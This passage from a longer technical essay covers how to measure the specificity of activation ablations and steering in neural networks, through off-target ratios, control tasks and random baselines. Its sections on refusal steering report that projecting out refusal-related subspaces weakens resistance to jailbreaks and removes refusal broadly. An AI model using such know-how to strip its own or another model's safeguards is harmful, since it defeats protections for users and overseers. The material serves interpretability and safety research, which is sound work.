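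In the example, removing the plain gradient gives the higher ratio but leaves information about the target in the activations. The target readout becomes zero for every input, but the difference between the second and third coordinates remains. It has a correlation of 0.6 with the old target value, so a newly trained linear probe could recover 36% of the target's variance. After the covariance-weighted gradient is removed, a linear probe could recover none of it. The original readout still has 12% of its old variance, but this is noise uncorrelated with the old value. This noise also makes the target effect, 2.37, larger than the target's standard deviation of 2.24.

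A small dataset from *LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts from activations, reverses the ranking. The concept Z and the first coordinate X₁ are independent, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the second coordinate is their sum, X₂ = X₁ + Z. A readout that recovers Z has to compute X₂ − X₁, so its weights are (−1, 1), where the −1 only cancels noise. If the off-target behaviour is X₁ itself, removing the gradient direction gives a ratio of only 2, because the gradient runs partly along X₁. The covariance-weighted direction is (0, 1), which has no X₁ component, so its ratio is infinite. Neither choice of direction is better in general, even in a linear model with two dimensions.

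### Removing several directions

For a subspace with basis P, the mean squared effect on a readout is

gᵀPPᵀΣPPᵀg.

The variance no longer cancels, because the two readouts can rely on different directions within the subspace. If we remove the first two axes of the example together, the target effect is 2 and the off-target effect is 10, a ratio of 0.2. If the first coordinate had a variance of 1 instead of 100 on another set of texts, the off-target effect would be 1.08 and the ratio 1.9, more than nine times as high for the same network and subspace. Removing the second axis alone gives a ratio of 5 on both sets of texts.

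The projection also deletes the constant part of each coordinate, which can shift the ratio in the same way. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) adds a constant to restore the average. For the projection used here, that means replacing h with h − PPᵀ(h − μ), where μ is the average activation.

### Assumption: the concept has a subspace of its own

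*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) formalizes the hope behind most concept ablations. It divides activation space into a concept subspace and its orthogonal complement (the set of directions at right angles to that subspace), which should hold everything else.

In the linear case, an ablation makes the target readout zero for every activation only if the removed subspace contains g_T, and it leaves the off-target readout unchanged only if that subspace is orthogonal to g_O. Both conditions can hold only if g_T and g_O are orthogonal. In the example their inner product is 0.2, so no projection of this kind can erase the target completely and spare the other behaviour. A ratio of 10 may therefore reflect how the network stores the two behaviours rather than a poor choice of subspace.

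Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, directly controlled how a model stored a concept. They trained a small autoencoder to compress a colour's red, green and blue values into a vector of four numbers, scaled to length one, and then reconstruct the colour. During training, they pulled examples labelled "red" towards the first dimension. Only about 83 of the 96,064 training samples had this label, and they left the positions of most other colours to training. They then deleted the red dimension by zeroing the weights that write to it and read from it.

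| Increase in mean squared error | Red | Cyan | Lime, purple, black, grey, white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red dimension deleted | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Red dimension deleted, other colours kept off it in training | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

We would expect an error of one third if the network answered "red" with a random colour, so the deletion worked. But it damaged cyan just as badly, because cyan is the opposite of red and the network had stored it at the negative end of the same dimension. The off-target ratio is slightly below 1 with cyan in the denominator, and infinite with lime, to the precision reported.

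For the second network, Fraser and Wielopolski added penalties that pushed every colour off the red dimension early in training, then let the pull on red examples dominate. Deleting the dimension now left cyan intact. This is good evidence that separability depends on how a network was trained, but the comparison is not perfectly controlled. The second network also had a fifth dimension and an extra hidden layer, and both rows describe networks picked from 60 training runs partly for their selectivity. Selectivity after deletion varied a lot between runs of the second design. Language models, which must represent far more concepts, have not been tested.

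They also spared cyan in the first network with a gentler method, removing the red component only from activations that pointed towards red. Red's error rose by 0.28 and cyan's did not change. The projection analysed above instead removes both positive and negative coordinates, so a researcher who projects out "plural" with the standard formula also removes whatever the network stores in the opposite direction.

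### Assumption: effects are roughly linear

In a linear model, halving the strength of an intervention halves both effects and leaves the ratio unchanged. In a nonlinear model, the ratio depends on the strength, so a direction that looks specific under a weak intervention may not be specific under full removal.

The colour network partly supports the assumption. Fraser and Wielopolski reasoned that if the decoder is locally linear, the squared error should grow with the square of a colour's similarity to red. It did so under the gentler intervention, with an R² of 0.99, but under deletion it grew with the cube of the similarity. They suggest this is because the network rescales the vector to length one after the deletion, which is not a linear step; transformers also rescale their activations.

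The evidence for linearity in language models is mixed. *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (2026) reports that as transformers grow, small linear models better describe how a local disturbance travels through the layers. But *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) finds that changing many neurons at once can produce sizeable nonlinear effects and interactions that a linear estimate misses. Removing a whole subspace is a large change, so local linearity may not be enough.

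*SteerCheck* (2026) makes a more direct comparison. It adds different directions to a model's activations (steering) and compares each direction's effect on a behaviour with its cosine to a reference direction. If only the component along the reference mattered, the effect would be proportional to the cosine. Measured as a percentage of the reference direction's effect, the effect rose 44 points as the cosine went from 0 to 0.30, but only 27 more from 0.30 to 1. This is not clean evidence of nonlinearity, because the experiment scaled each direction to change the model's output distribution by the same KL divergence. The experiment also covers only one behaviour in one layer of one model. The result is still a reason not to estimate an off-target effect from a cosine.

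The choice of measure can introduce nonlinearity even when the logits are linear. Suppose a model chooses between two verbs, with a logit difference in favour of the right one of 1 for agreement and 5 for tense. An ablation lowers both differences by 1. The log-probability of the right verb falls by 0.38 nats for agreement and 0.011 nats for tense. The ratio is 33, although the ablation changed both logit differences equally, because the model started with a much higher probability on the right verb for tense.

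In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) use log-odds because changes in log-odds are more likely to add up when probabilities are very high or low. They generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They then steered with the feature most correlated with each concept and used a probe on the final layer to measure how all the concepts changed. The effect of steering with two features at once almost exactly equalled the sum of their separate effects, with R² values between 0.98 and 1.00.

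The features were not very selective, though. Mueller and colleagues divide a feature's effect on its own concept by the sum of its effects on the values of all other concepts. The averages ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across twelve combinations of model, autoencoder and training data. These scores look worse than they are because the denominator sums seven to nine effects, so a score of 0.25 means the target moved roughly twice as much as a typical other value. But even a score of 0.84 means substantial side effects. These can occur despite the near-perfect additivity because, in the linear formula, additivity holds whatever the weights are, while selectivity requires g_Oᵀu to be close to zero.

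### Assumption: the two effects share a scale

In the example, the target has a standard deviation of 2.24 and the off-target behaviour one of about 10. Removing the target gradient changes the target by 100% of its standard deviation and the off-target behaviour by 2.2% of its standard deviation. Dividing each effect by the standard deviation of its behaviour therefore raises the ratio from 10 to about 45. Using mean squared changes instead of root mean squared changes, without this division, would raise it from 10 to 100.

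Raw units make sense if both readouts are logit differences and a shift of one nat matters equally in each. Dividing by the spread is better for measuring what share of each behaviour the ablation disrupted. For a fixed pair of behaviours, both choices rank the directions in the same order, because the conversion multiplies every ratio by 4.5. The order can change when a study compares different concepts, each with its own target and control. Without a shared scale, a concept may have the highest ratio only because its control readout varies least.

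### Assumption: the off-target behaviour is independent of the concept

The off-target readout in the example gives the second coordinate a weight of 0.2. The ratio is 10 whether the resulting effect is collateral damage from shared storage or a correct consequence of removing a concept that the behaviour really depends on. Holstege and colleagues give the example of software that matches CVs to professions. Some professions are strongly associated with gender, so erasing gender can make the predictions worse even if the method removes only gender.

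The off-target effect depends on the overlap between u and the readout g_O, not on the overlap between two directions found from activations, so checking that two concepts' directions are at right angles is not a reliable test of independence. In the example, the covariance-weighted directions for the two behaviours are almost exactly at right angles, with a cosine of 0.008, yet removing the target's direction still has an off-target effect of 0.38. Subtracting the small overlap first raises the ratio only from 6.25 to 6.5.

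*Behavioral Couplings* (2026) reports a similar result in language models. Steering towards one behaviour also produced a second, untargeted behaviour. The steering vector still produced both behaviours after the untargeted behaviour's direction was removed from it at every layer.

Holstege and colleagues show that preserving a task depends on whether its directions and the concept's are at right angles after whitening, a transformation that gives every direction the same variance and removes correlations. In the linear case, this is the same as asking whether the two readouts are uncorrelated. Right angles in the raw space are the wrong criterion for statistical independence. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) makes a comparable covariance adjustment to directions in a model's output space and treats values near zero as a sign that concepts are separable. Such values are weak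 evidence on their own because, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes, even random concepts can be nearly orthogonal in a high-dimensional space.

### Assumption: nothing downstream compensates

The derivation assumes that the weights g_T and g_O stay fixed when the direction is removed. In a real network, later layers may partly restore what an ablation removed. If they restored 80% of the lost target effect and none of the off-target effect, a ratio of 10 would fall to 2, even though the subspace carried the concept just as before. A low ratio is therefore weaker evidence against a subspace than it would be in the linear case.

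### Naming the quantity

One direction in the example has a ratio of 10, 45 or 100 depending on the units, and a rank-two subspace has a ratio of 0.2 or 1.9 depending on the texts. All of these numbers are calculated correctly, but they measure different things. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should specify the question an interpretability study addresses by naming its estimand, the quantity that would settle the question if it could be computed exactly. They distinguish the estimand from the estimator, the procedure that approximates it from data.

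If a projection removes subspace S at layer 8 from every token position, a full statement of an off-target ratio might be the RMS change in the logit difference between "are" and "is", over sentences drawn from a given corpus, divided by the same quantity for "barked" and "bark". Changing the corpus, layer, scale or control behaviour changes the estimand, and the phrase "the specificity of the number subspace" does not identify any of them.

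When the colour dimension is deleted, the error on cyan is a serious side effect if the aim was to remove red, but half of the intended effect if the aim was to remove the contrast between red and cyan. The measurements are consistent with both descriptions, so the researcher has to choose one before putting cyan in the numerator or the denominator.

Joshi and colleagues also use the estimand to limit what a study may conclude. They sort claims by the three levels of Judea Pearl's causal ladder: association, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in one particular case. An ablation supports a claim about its average effect on the prompts tested. It does not establish that only this subspace would work. It also does not give meaning to the individual basis vectors, since PPᵀ is the same for every orthonormal basis of the subspace.

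In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, roughly half could be read as stronger than the method supported. This figure is only a rough indication of how common the problem is, because a language model made the initial classifications and many of the mismatches depend on how one reads verbs such as "encodes".

Some researchers reply that interpretability should be judged by its success on well-chosen practical tasks, whether or not it identifies the true internal variables. Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a test task is informative about other situations only if it rules out explanations that would fail there. Both positions seem right for different uses of a ratio. An engineer choosing between two ablations for a fixed set of prompts can compare their effects on those prompts. But a researcher who says that the model stores grammatical number in a subspace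 is predicting results on untested sentences and control tasks, and one ratio from one corpus is weak evidence for that prediction.

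## Choosing the behaviour that should stay unchanged

The off-target ratio depends on which control task the researcher uses for the denominator, and an easy task makes almost any ablation look precise. In the earlier invented example, ablating the chosen subspace raised the loss by 0.80 nats on subject-verb agreement and 0.10 on tense. Suppose that it also raises the loss by 0.40 nats on verbs that agree with the object ("The dog chased the cats that" followed by "were") and by 0.01 on simple sums. The off-target ratio is 2 with object agreement as the control, 8 with tense and 80 with sums. Averaging over many tasks doesn't solve the problem, because easy tasks lower the average even when the ablation does substantial damage to a more informative one. Across object agreement and nine tasks like the sums, the average increase in loss is 0.049 nats and the ratio is about 16.

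The sums are a weak control because they have little in common with the target. Ablating a subspace that carries information about nouns would rarely affect them, so a good score shows only that the ablation did not severely damage the model. Object number is a harder test because it involves the same words and the same kind of information as the target. Ablating a subspace that carried "plural" for every noun would fail this test.

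### General, control and robust specificity

*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) distinguishes three levels of specificity, based on which off-target behaviours an intervention preserves. An intervention has general specificity if it preserves fluency and unrelated abilities, control specificity if it preserves behaviour closely related to the target, and robust specificity if it still preserves that related behaviour when the inputs change, such as when someone tries to trick the model.

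| | Reducing false refusals | Making answers follow a supplied passage |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Comply with harmless requests that sound harmful | Give the passage's answer when it contradicts the model's memory |
| General | Fluency, general knowledge, school maths | The same |
| Control | Refuse harmful requests | Answer from memory when there is no passage |
| Robust | Refuse harmful requests that come with a jailbreak | Answer correctly when the passage is irrelevant |

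In a typical false refusal, a model declines to explain how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. A jailbreak is text designed to get a model past its safety training. For the robust test, Goyal and Daumé put each of 25 jailbreaks in front of 100 harmful requests, making 2,500 prompts.

They compared five methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Four of the methods add a direction to the activations, found by subtracting average activations, training a linear classifier, training a vector to make the desired answers more likely, or combining the last two. The fifth, partial orthogonalisation, is an ablation. It finds one direction for false refusals and another for justified ones, subtracts some of the second from the first, and projects the result out of the activations.

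Steering largely passed the first two levels and failed the third. When the aim was to reduce false refusals, only the trained vector in Qwen-7B caused statistically significant losses in general performance, where accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 0.62 to 0.33. Safety on plain harmful requests fell significantly in 4 of the 20 combinations of model and method, by 0.07 to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Safety under jailbreaks fell in all 20, by 0.05 to 0.30.

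The ablation in Llama-8B raised compliance with harmless requests by 0.09, from 0.84 to 0.93.

| Off-target behaviour | Before | Change | Off-target ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 0.55 | −0.01 | 9 |
| Safety on harmful requests | 0.97 | −0.03 | 3 |
| Safety on harmful requests with jailbreaks | 0.55 | −0.25 | 0.36 |

The first two changes are too small to distinguish from noise, so the ratios of 9 and 3 are very rough. The third change is large enough to distinguish, and it shows that the ablation weakened the model's resistance to jailbreaks by almost three times as much as it improved the target. On a harder set of harmless requests, the target effect was 0.57 instead of 0.09. Using 0.57 would make all three ratios about six times as high but leave their order unchanged.

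Part of the contrast between the last two rows may come from different starting refusal rates. A model that refuses nearly all plain harmful requests probably does so by a wide margin, so a push towards compliance flips few of its answers. Many jailbroken requests are already close to the boundary between refusing and complying. Goyal and Daumé offer a related explanation. When the activations are plotted along their two directions of greatest variance, harmful requests with jailbreaks lie close to harmless requests, so a direction that raises compliance with harmless requests also raises it for jailbroken ones.

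The good control scores also deserve some suspicion because the researchers used the control behaviour to set up the interventions. They added harmful requests with refusals to the training examples, and chose the strength and position of each intervention to balance the target against the control. The control behaviour is therefore not an independent test of the interventions. Adding the harmful requests seems to have made little difference, though, since leaving them out gave similar results at all three levels.

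The passage experiments followed the same pattern. In one example, the question is who won the 1994 college basketball championship, and the irrelevant passage names the 1996 winner. Steering Llama-8B with a difference of averages made it follow contradicting passages 17 percentage points more often. Its score fell by 1 point when there was no passage and by 21 points when the passage was irrelevant.

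### Testing one attribute against another

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of entity attributes, such as a city's country, continent, language and time zone. It covers 3,552 cities, as well as Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. The attributes of one entity are good controls for each other because the model has to recover them all from the same name, such as "Paris".

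The test uses interchange interventions. Suppose a researcher claims that some subspace carries the continent. They run the model on "Tokyo is a large city", copy the coordinates in that subspace into a run on "Paris is in the continent of", and check that the answer changes from "Europe" to "Asia". Then they make the same swap in "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be "French". The benchmark scores both parts:

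Cause = share of prompts about the target attribute on which the answer changes to the source's value

Iso = share of prompts about other attributes on which the answer stays the same

Disentangle = (Cause + Iso) / 2

An off-target ratio for the same data would be Cause / (1 − Iso). An intervention with a Cause of 0.80 and an Iso of 0.90 has a ratio of 8 and a Disentangle score of 0.85. A very weak intervention with a Cause of 0.08 and an Iso of 0.99 also has a ratio of 8, but its Disentangle score is only 0.535. Like the harmonic mean, the average of Cause and Iso penalises an intervention that has little effect.

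The baseline for the Disentangle score is 50%, which is what an intervention that changed nothing would get. Its Cause would be 0, and its Iso would be 1 because the researchers generally restrict the test to questions that the model answers correctly. In Llama2-7B, on entities absent from the training data, swapping the whole activation scored 40.5%, directions from PCA 39.5% and features from a sparse autoencoder 48.6%, all below this baseline. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a subspace to produce the desired answers after a swap, scored 56.5%. A version that Huang and colleagues also trained to preserve the other attributes scored highest, at 60.1%, about ten points above the baseline.

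### Using several tasks as controls for each other

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, applied this approach to circuits, small sets of a network's parts thought to produce a behaviour. They used six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, working out who receives an object in a sentence with two names, a multiple-choice question about colours, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. For each example, they estimated how much each part of the model mattered and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit was the set of parts kept for at least half of its examples.

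They then set each circuit to zero and measured accuracy on every task. For each task and model, they plotted the accuracy lost from removing the task's own circuit against the average loss from removing the other five tasks' circuits. A point on the diagonal means that removing the task's own circuit reduces accuracy no more than removing another task's circuit does on average. The specificity gap is the point's height above the diagonal. This table gives the average gap over tasks and five models, in percentage points, for two ways of estimating importance.

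| Circuit made of | EAP-IG | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) | 0.7 | 5.4 |
| Individual MLP neurons | 29.4 | 26.8 |

They also built circuits from sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B. The gap for these circuits was 28.3% of the model's original accuracy, compared with 29.7% for circuits built from neurons and no gap for those built from whole components.

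With EAP-IG, removing a component circuit reduced accuracy on its task more than removing a random set of the same size and composition, by an average of 56% of the original accuracy. These circuits would pass a comparison with random components, but they fail a comparison with other tasks. Overlap between circuits explains much of this failure. The EAP-IG circuits of two different tasks share on average 56% of the components that appear in either one. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of those were entire MLP blocks, which probably perform computations that every task needs. Very large losses can also hide a difference between tasks, since accuracy can't fall below zero.

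The gap of nearly 30 points for neurons is good evidence of specificity, but the average obscures a complete failure, since removing the neuron circuit for the two-name task had no effect on that task. Removing a typical task circuit damaged the right task, but the circuit contained only about 4% of the neurons that mattered for any one example.

The choice of controls affects this gap too. The two sets of science questions come from the same benchmark, and their neuron circuits overlap more than those of other pairs. This makes each a demanding control for the other, but it contributes only one fifth of the average. A full grid, with a row for each circuit and a column for each task, would show the results for such pairs separately.

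### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists use a stronger design, the double dissociation, for a similar problem. If a patient with brain damage fails at task A but manages task B, the damaged region may be specific to A, or A may just be harder, so that any injury affects it first. A double dissociation adds a second patient, with different damage, who fails at B but manages A. In the classic example, from memory research, the patient H.M. could repeat a short list of digits but couldn't form lasting new memories, while K.F. could form long-term memories but could repeat only a digit or two.

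For ablations, the design needs two subspaces and two tasks. In the invented example, ablating the agreement subspace S reduced performance by 0.80 nats on agreement (T) and 0.10 on tense (O), while ablating the tense subspace S′ reduced it by 0.20 on agreement and 0.50 on tense. Ablating its own subspace harms each task more than ablating the other one, so the fragility of one task can't explain the result, as with the own-versus-other gap.

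Multiplying the two off-target ratios gives a single number:

[E(S, T) / E(S, O)] × [E(S′, O) / E(S′, T)] = 8 × 2.5 = 20

The product doesn't depend on how the tasks are scaled. If every effect on tense were twice as large, the first factor would halve and the second would double. But the product can hide an imbalance, because factors of 200 and 0.1 also give 20. Researchers should therefore report both factors along with the product.

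Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, ran half of such a test. They showed image-recognition networks pictures of black and white dots that varied in the total number of dots (1 to 30) and the proportion that were white (in seven steps). For each quantity, they averaged the activations over the other quantity and used PCA to find a subspace of one or two dimensions. They also trained linear decoders to read each quantity from the activations. Then they replaced the activations within one quantity's subspace with their average and measured how much the error of the other quantity's decoder increased, without retraining it.

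In AlexNet, an older network, number and proportion were only partly independent after training on natural photographs. Removing the proportion subspace raised the average error for number from 1.27 to 3.24 dots, and removing the number subspace raised the error for proportion from 0.17 to 0.51 steps. Always guessing the median would give errors of 7.48 dots and 1.65 steps, so the ablations removed about a third of the number decoder's advantage over guessing and about a quarter of the proportion decoder's. The separation was better in Swin-T, a newer network, where the error rose only from 1.44 to 1.65 for number and from 0.26 to 0.39 for proportion.

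An untrained EfficientNet-B0 had the best result, with no extra error in either direction. But its decoders were already worse than guessing the median, so they had no useful accuracy for the ablation to remove. Cho and colleagues treat such results as uninterpretable. This is a sensible precaution for any off-target task, because an absence of damage is informative only if the model could do the task before the ablation.

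They also distorted the activations to widen or narrow the angle between the two subspaces by up to 15 degrees. A wider angle reduced the cross-damage but had little effect on how accurately new decoders read the two quantities. Accurate decoding of two concepts is therefore weak evidence that a researcher can remove one without harming the other.

The study doesn't report how much ablating each subspace damages its own quantity. Ablating a subspace that carried nothing would also cause little damage to the other quantity, so showing a double dissociation requires all four numbers, the effect of each ablation on each quantity. The decoders, like the probes in SAEBench, also don't measure the network's own behaviour.

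### Side effects that nobody listed

All these designs need a list of controls, and an ablation can damage a behaviour that isn't on the list. Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Beyond Accuracy*. They tried 37 ways of suppressing language-related variation in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B, using 250 maths problems in each of 11 languages. Some researchers hope this kind of suppression will improve a model's reasoning in many languages, because the variation may act as noise. This table shows the version with the highest accuracy and the version with the most answers that were both correct and in the right language.

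| Intervention | Correct | In the right language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.80% | 99.82% | 62.62% |
| Rank-10 subspace, half removed | 65.75% | 80.58% | 53.82% |
| Rank-1 subspace, fully removed | 64.47% | 99.31% | 64.22% |

The rank-10 intervention raised accuracy by about 3 points, but the share of answers that were correct but in the wrong language also rose, from 0.2% to nearly 12%. Measuring accuracy alone would miss this change. The model seems to have gained accuracy by switching to languages in which it reasons better. A control experiment that left the activations untouched and replaced the worked examples in the prompt with Chinese ones supports this reading. In the nine languages other than English and Chinese, accuracy rose by 3.42 points and the share of answers in the right language fell by 95.45 points.

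The rank-1 version improved the joint score by 1.60 points, or about 44 of 2,750 answers. Since it was the best of 37 versions, some of that gain is probably luck.

Whether the switch of language counts as off-target depends on the aim, as with cyan in the colour network. Punglia and colleagues wanted the answer to stay in the language of the question, so for them the switch is damage. The intervention also failed to erase the language information, since newly trained classifiers could still identify the language from the activations more than 99.7% of the time, even after full projection.

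It would help if researchers could predict from the geometry of the activations which behaviours to check. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, tested this on five categories of request that a model might refuse: harmful, copyright, sexual, deceptive and against policy. For each category, they compared activations under an instruction to comply with activations under an instruction to follow safety rules, and used PCA on the differences to find a rank-2 subspace. They projected out each subspace in turn and measured how much this changed the difference between the log-probabilities of "REFUSE" and "COMPLY" (the first minus the second, in nats).

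| Model | Effect on own category | Average effect on other categories | Off-target ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 4.06 | 3.71 | 1.09 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.03 | 4.73 | 1.06 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.11 | 2.99 | 1.04 |

Random subspaces of the same rank had effects 147 to 319 times smaller than those of the category subspaces. A null ratio would therefore make the category subspaces look extremely specific, while the off-target ratio shows almost no specificity. The low off-target ratios are not very surprising, because all five categories lead to refusal and the projected subspaces still included the variation tied to that decision. As a result, removing "refusal of copyright requests" mostly removed refusal in general.

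Sharma and colleagues measured how far two categories' subspaces overlapped after removing the shared decision-related part, but this overlap was a poor guide to the size of the side effects. High overlap marked pairs that could affect each other, but some of these pairs had weak effects, and some pairs with low overlap had strong ones. Overlap is also symmetric, so it cannot capture effects that depend on which of the two subspaces is removed. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the deceptive subspace strongly affected sexual and harmful requests, while the reverse effects were small. Subspaces closer to the refuse-or-comply decision tended to have wider effects. This fits the linear case, where the damage depends on how a behaviour uses the removed direction and not on the angle between two concepts.

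The alternative is to search the model's outputs for changes. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) automates this search. The method groups prompts by topic and collects answers from the original model and the changed one. A language model reads about 20 pairs of answers from one group and describes how the two models differ. A second language model then reads the description and new answers, without being told which model wrote each one, and scores how well each answer fits the description. The method keeps a description only if these scores separate the two models better than chance, after correcting for the number of descriptions tested.

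As a check, the researchers gave one copy of a model a hidden instruction to adopt one of 36 personalities, and tested each personality four times. The method identified the right personality every time from prompts about other traits.

They then tried it on a Llama-3-8B model after ten facts in its weights had been edited with a technique called ROME. About 37 of 50 descriptions based on one set of prompts passed the test. The edited model tended to bring up the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, and to describe entertainers as political figures. One of the edits had involved Tirana, the capital of Albania, but few researchers would have thought to include Albanian politics among their controls. The edited model was also more likely to justify harm or deception. A standard personality test that checks only whether the model's next word is "Yes" or "No" had found almost no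 change.

The search finds only what its prompts bring out. For a model that another team had trained to forget Harry Potter, none of 135 descriptions passed on prompts about personality, but about 10 of 50 passed on prompts to complete a text about a person or thing. On the completion prompts, the changed model left more blanks and made more factual errors, though the effect was mild. Pope and colleagues also note that the method is based on typical answers, so it can miss rare or adversarial failures like the jailbreaks in Goyal and Daumé's tests.

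These experiments compared models with different weights, but the method could also compare a model with and without a subspace. Each side effect it found could then become the denominator of an off-target ratio. The researcher would need to measure each effect again on fresh prompts, because effects that stand out in a search tend to look larger in that search than they really are.

### When the other behaviour ought to change

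Zero off-target change may be the wrong goal when concepts are related, as gender and profession are in the CV software example. Li and Subramani similarly suggest that reusing the same circuit components for many tasks may help a model to generalise, in which case few tasks would have a circuit of their own.

The objection applies to some of the attributes in RAVEL. For example, a city's country determines its continent. Suppose a researcher swaps the country subspace from "Tokyo" into a prompt about Paris, and the model now places Paris in Japan. The Iso score is higher if the model still places Paris in Europe, although no city in Japan is in Europe. A model that worked out the continent from the country would answer Asia and score lower, even though its answers would be consistent. Huang and colleagues accept that some attributes may not be fully separable, and regard evidence of this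 as a finding about how the model organises its knowledge.

Researchers can choose controls that don't follow from the target. Latitude and longitude are a better pair than country and continent, because neither determines the other and the answers look alike. Researchers can also predict the off-target change and count only departures from the prediction. If the model derives the continent from the country, a swap from Tokyo should change "Europe" to "Asia", while a swap from Berlin should leave "Europe" unchanged. Suppose the country answer changes as intended in 80% of swaps, the continent changes to match the new country in 70% of swaps between continents, and the continent changes at all in only 5% of swaps within one. Using the 70% as off-target damage gives a ratio of 1.1, and using the 5% gives 16. The higher figure is fairer if the aim was to change the country and everything that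 follows from it, but not if the researcher claimed that the subspace carries only the country.

This approach is easy to abuse because almost any side effect can look like a logical consequence in hindsight, so the researcher should write down the expected changes before running the ablation. The objection also doesn't explain the worst results above. Helping with a prop knife doesn't imply helping with a disguised request for a bomb, and following a relevant passage doesn't imply naming the 1996 champion when asked about 1994.

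## Comparison with random, matched and scrambled-label subspaces

Even with good control tasks, a high off-target ratio may arise because the target behaviour is the first to fail when a researcher removes any part of the activation. The null ratio tests this with a comparison subspace that resembles the chosen one but should not carry the concept. A high null ratio is stronger evidence when the two subspaces are more alike.

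| Comparison subspace | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Random direction | Removing anything at all does this damage |
| Random subspace of equal rank | Removing this many directions does it |
| The same, at the same layers and positions | Any removal at this point in the network does it |
| Random subspace with the same activation variance | Removing this much of the activation does it |
| Subspace fitted by the same procedure to scrambled labels | Anything the procedure finds in these activations does it |

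The list runs roughly from the weakest comparison to the strictest, although the last two can change places.

### Why a random direction is a weak comparison

In a high-dimensional space, a random direction tends to be nearly perpendicular to any fixed direction. The squared coordinates of a random unit vector u in d dimensions add up to 1, and all axes are equivalent, so each squared coordinate averages 1/d. Any fixed direction g can serve as one of the axes, so u captures on average 1/d of g's squared length, and a random subspace of rank k captures k/d. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) note in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* that such a subspace also holds on average k/d of the trace of a fixed matrix such as a covariance matrix, whose trace is the total variance.

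Both shares affect the null ratio. In the linear case, the RMS effect of removing a direction is its overlap with the target's gradient times the standard deviation of the activations along it. Suppose the chosen direction has a cosine of c with the gradient and carries a share s of the total variance. For a random direction, c² and s are both around 1/d, so

null ratio ≈ d · c · √s.

With c = 0.5 and s = 0.04, the ratio is about 77 in a model with 768 numbers per activation and about 410 in one with 4,096. The ratio is higher in the wider model because the random direction is less important there, while the chosen direction is equally important in both.

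Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, found this pattern across 29 language models. Henry subtracts the average activation on matched sentences that don't express a concept from the average on sentences that do, follows the resulting direction from layer to layer, and removes it just after the zone in which it rotates. The target effect is the percentage reduction in the separation between the two groups of sentences at the final layer. Over 17 concepts, removing the concept direction reduced the separation by 66.3% on average, compared with 0.07% for a random direction. The median null ratio was 2,552.

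The models' widths run from 512 to 5,120, so 1/d runs from 0.195% down to 0.020%, and the random effect of 0.07% is within this range. When Henry plotted the ratio against width on logarithmic scales, the slope was 1.015, so doubling the width roughly doubles the ratio. Henry therefore treats the ratio as a description, not an effect size. An earlier version of the paper used a median ratio of 377 as evidence about how models encode concepts, and took a ratio of 863 for Gemma models as a sign of unusually precise encoding. Henry has withdrawn both claims. In the new data, Gemma has the lowest median ratio of the four model groups.

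Henry relies instead on a count. The concept direction beat all ten random directions in every one of 472 combinations of concept and model. This count does not grow in proportion to width, but the test is easy to pass. A direction with ten times the overlap expected by chance would beat ten random directions about 98% of the time, and in 4,096 dimensions ten times chance is only 0.24% of the squared length. The 472 combinations also exclude another 21, mostly in GPT-2 models, in which removing the concept direction did not reduce the separation between the groups. Because Henry defines the direction by that separation, removing it is almost certain to reduce the separation at the same layer. The result mainly shows that later layers don't fully rebuild the separation. Henry did not measure the effect on the models' output.

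### How many random draws

A single random direction is also an unreliable denominator. Its squared overlap with a fixed direction has a standard deviation of about 1.4 times the mean, and half of all draws fall below 0.46 times the mean. One low draw can make the null ratio several times too high. Averaging over n draws divides the standard deviation by √n.

Random baselines can be less stable in real networks. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) compares the neurons linked to each of 16 concepts with random sets of the same size. A few random sets included neurons that the model depends on heavily, and at the two later stages of training the spread of the random sets' effects kept growing as the researchers drew more sets. They therefore report how far the chosen neurons' effect exceeds the random average, in nats, without dividing by the spread.

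The number of draws also limits how strong a claim can be. A subspace that beats all n random ones has a p-value of 1/(n + 1), the smallest possible. Henry's ten draws give 0.09, and reaching 0.05 takes 19. Testing many concepts requires far more draws, because the p-values must also pass a correction for multiple tests. Under a standard correction, the strongest of 16 concepts needs a p-value no higher than 0.05/16, or 1/320. *Calibrated concept profiles* uses 320 random sets, so its smallest possible p-value is 1/321, just below that threshold. By the end of training, 8 of the 16 concepts exceeded every random set.

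### Matching rank and layer

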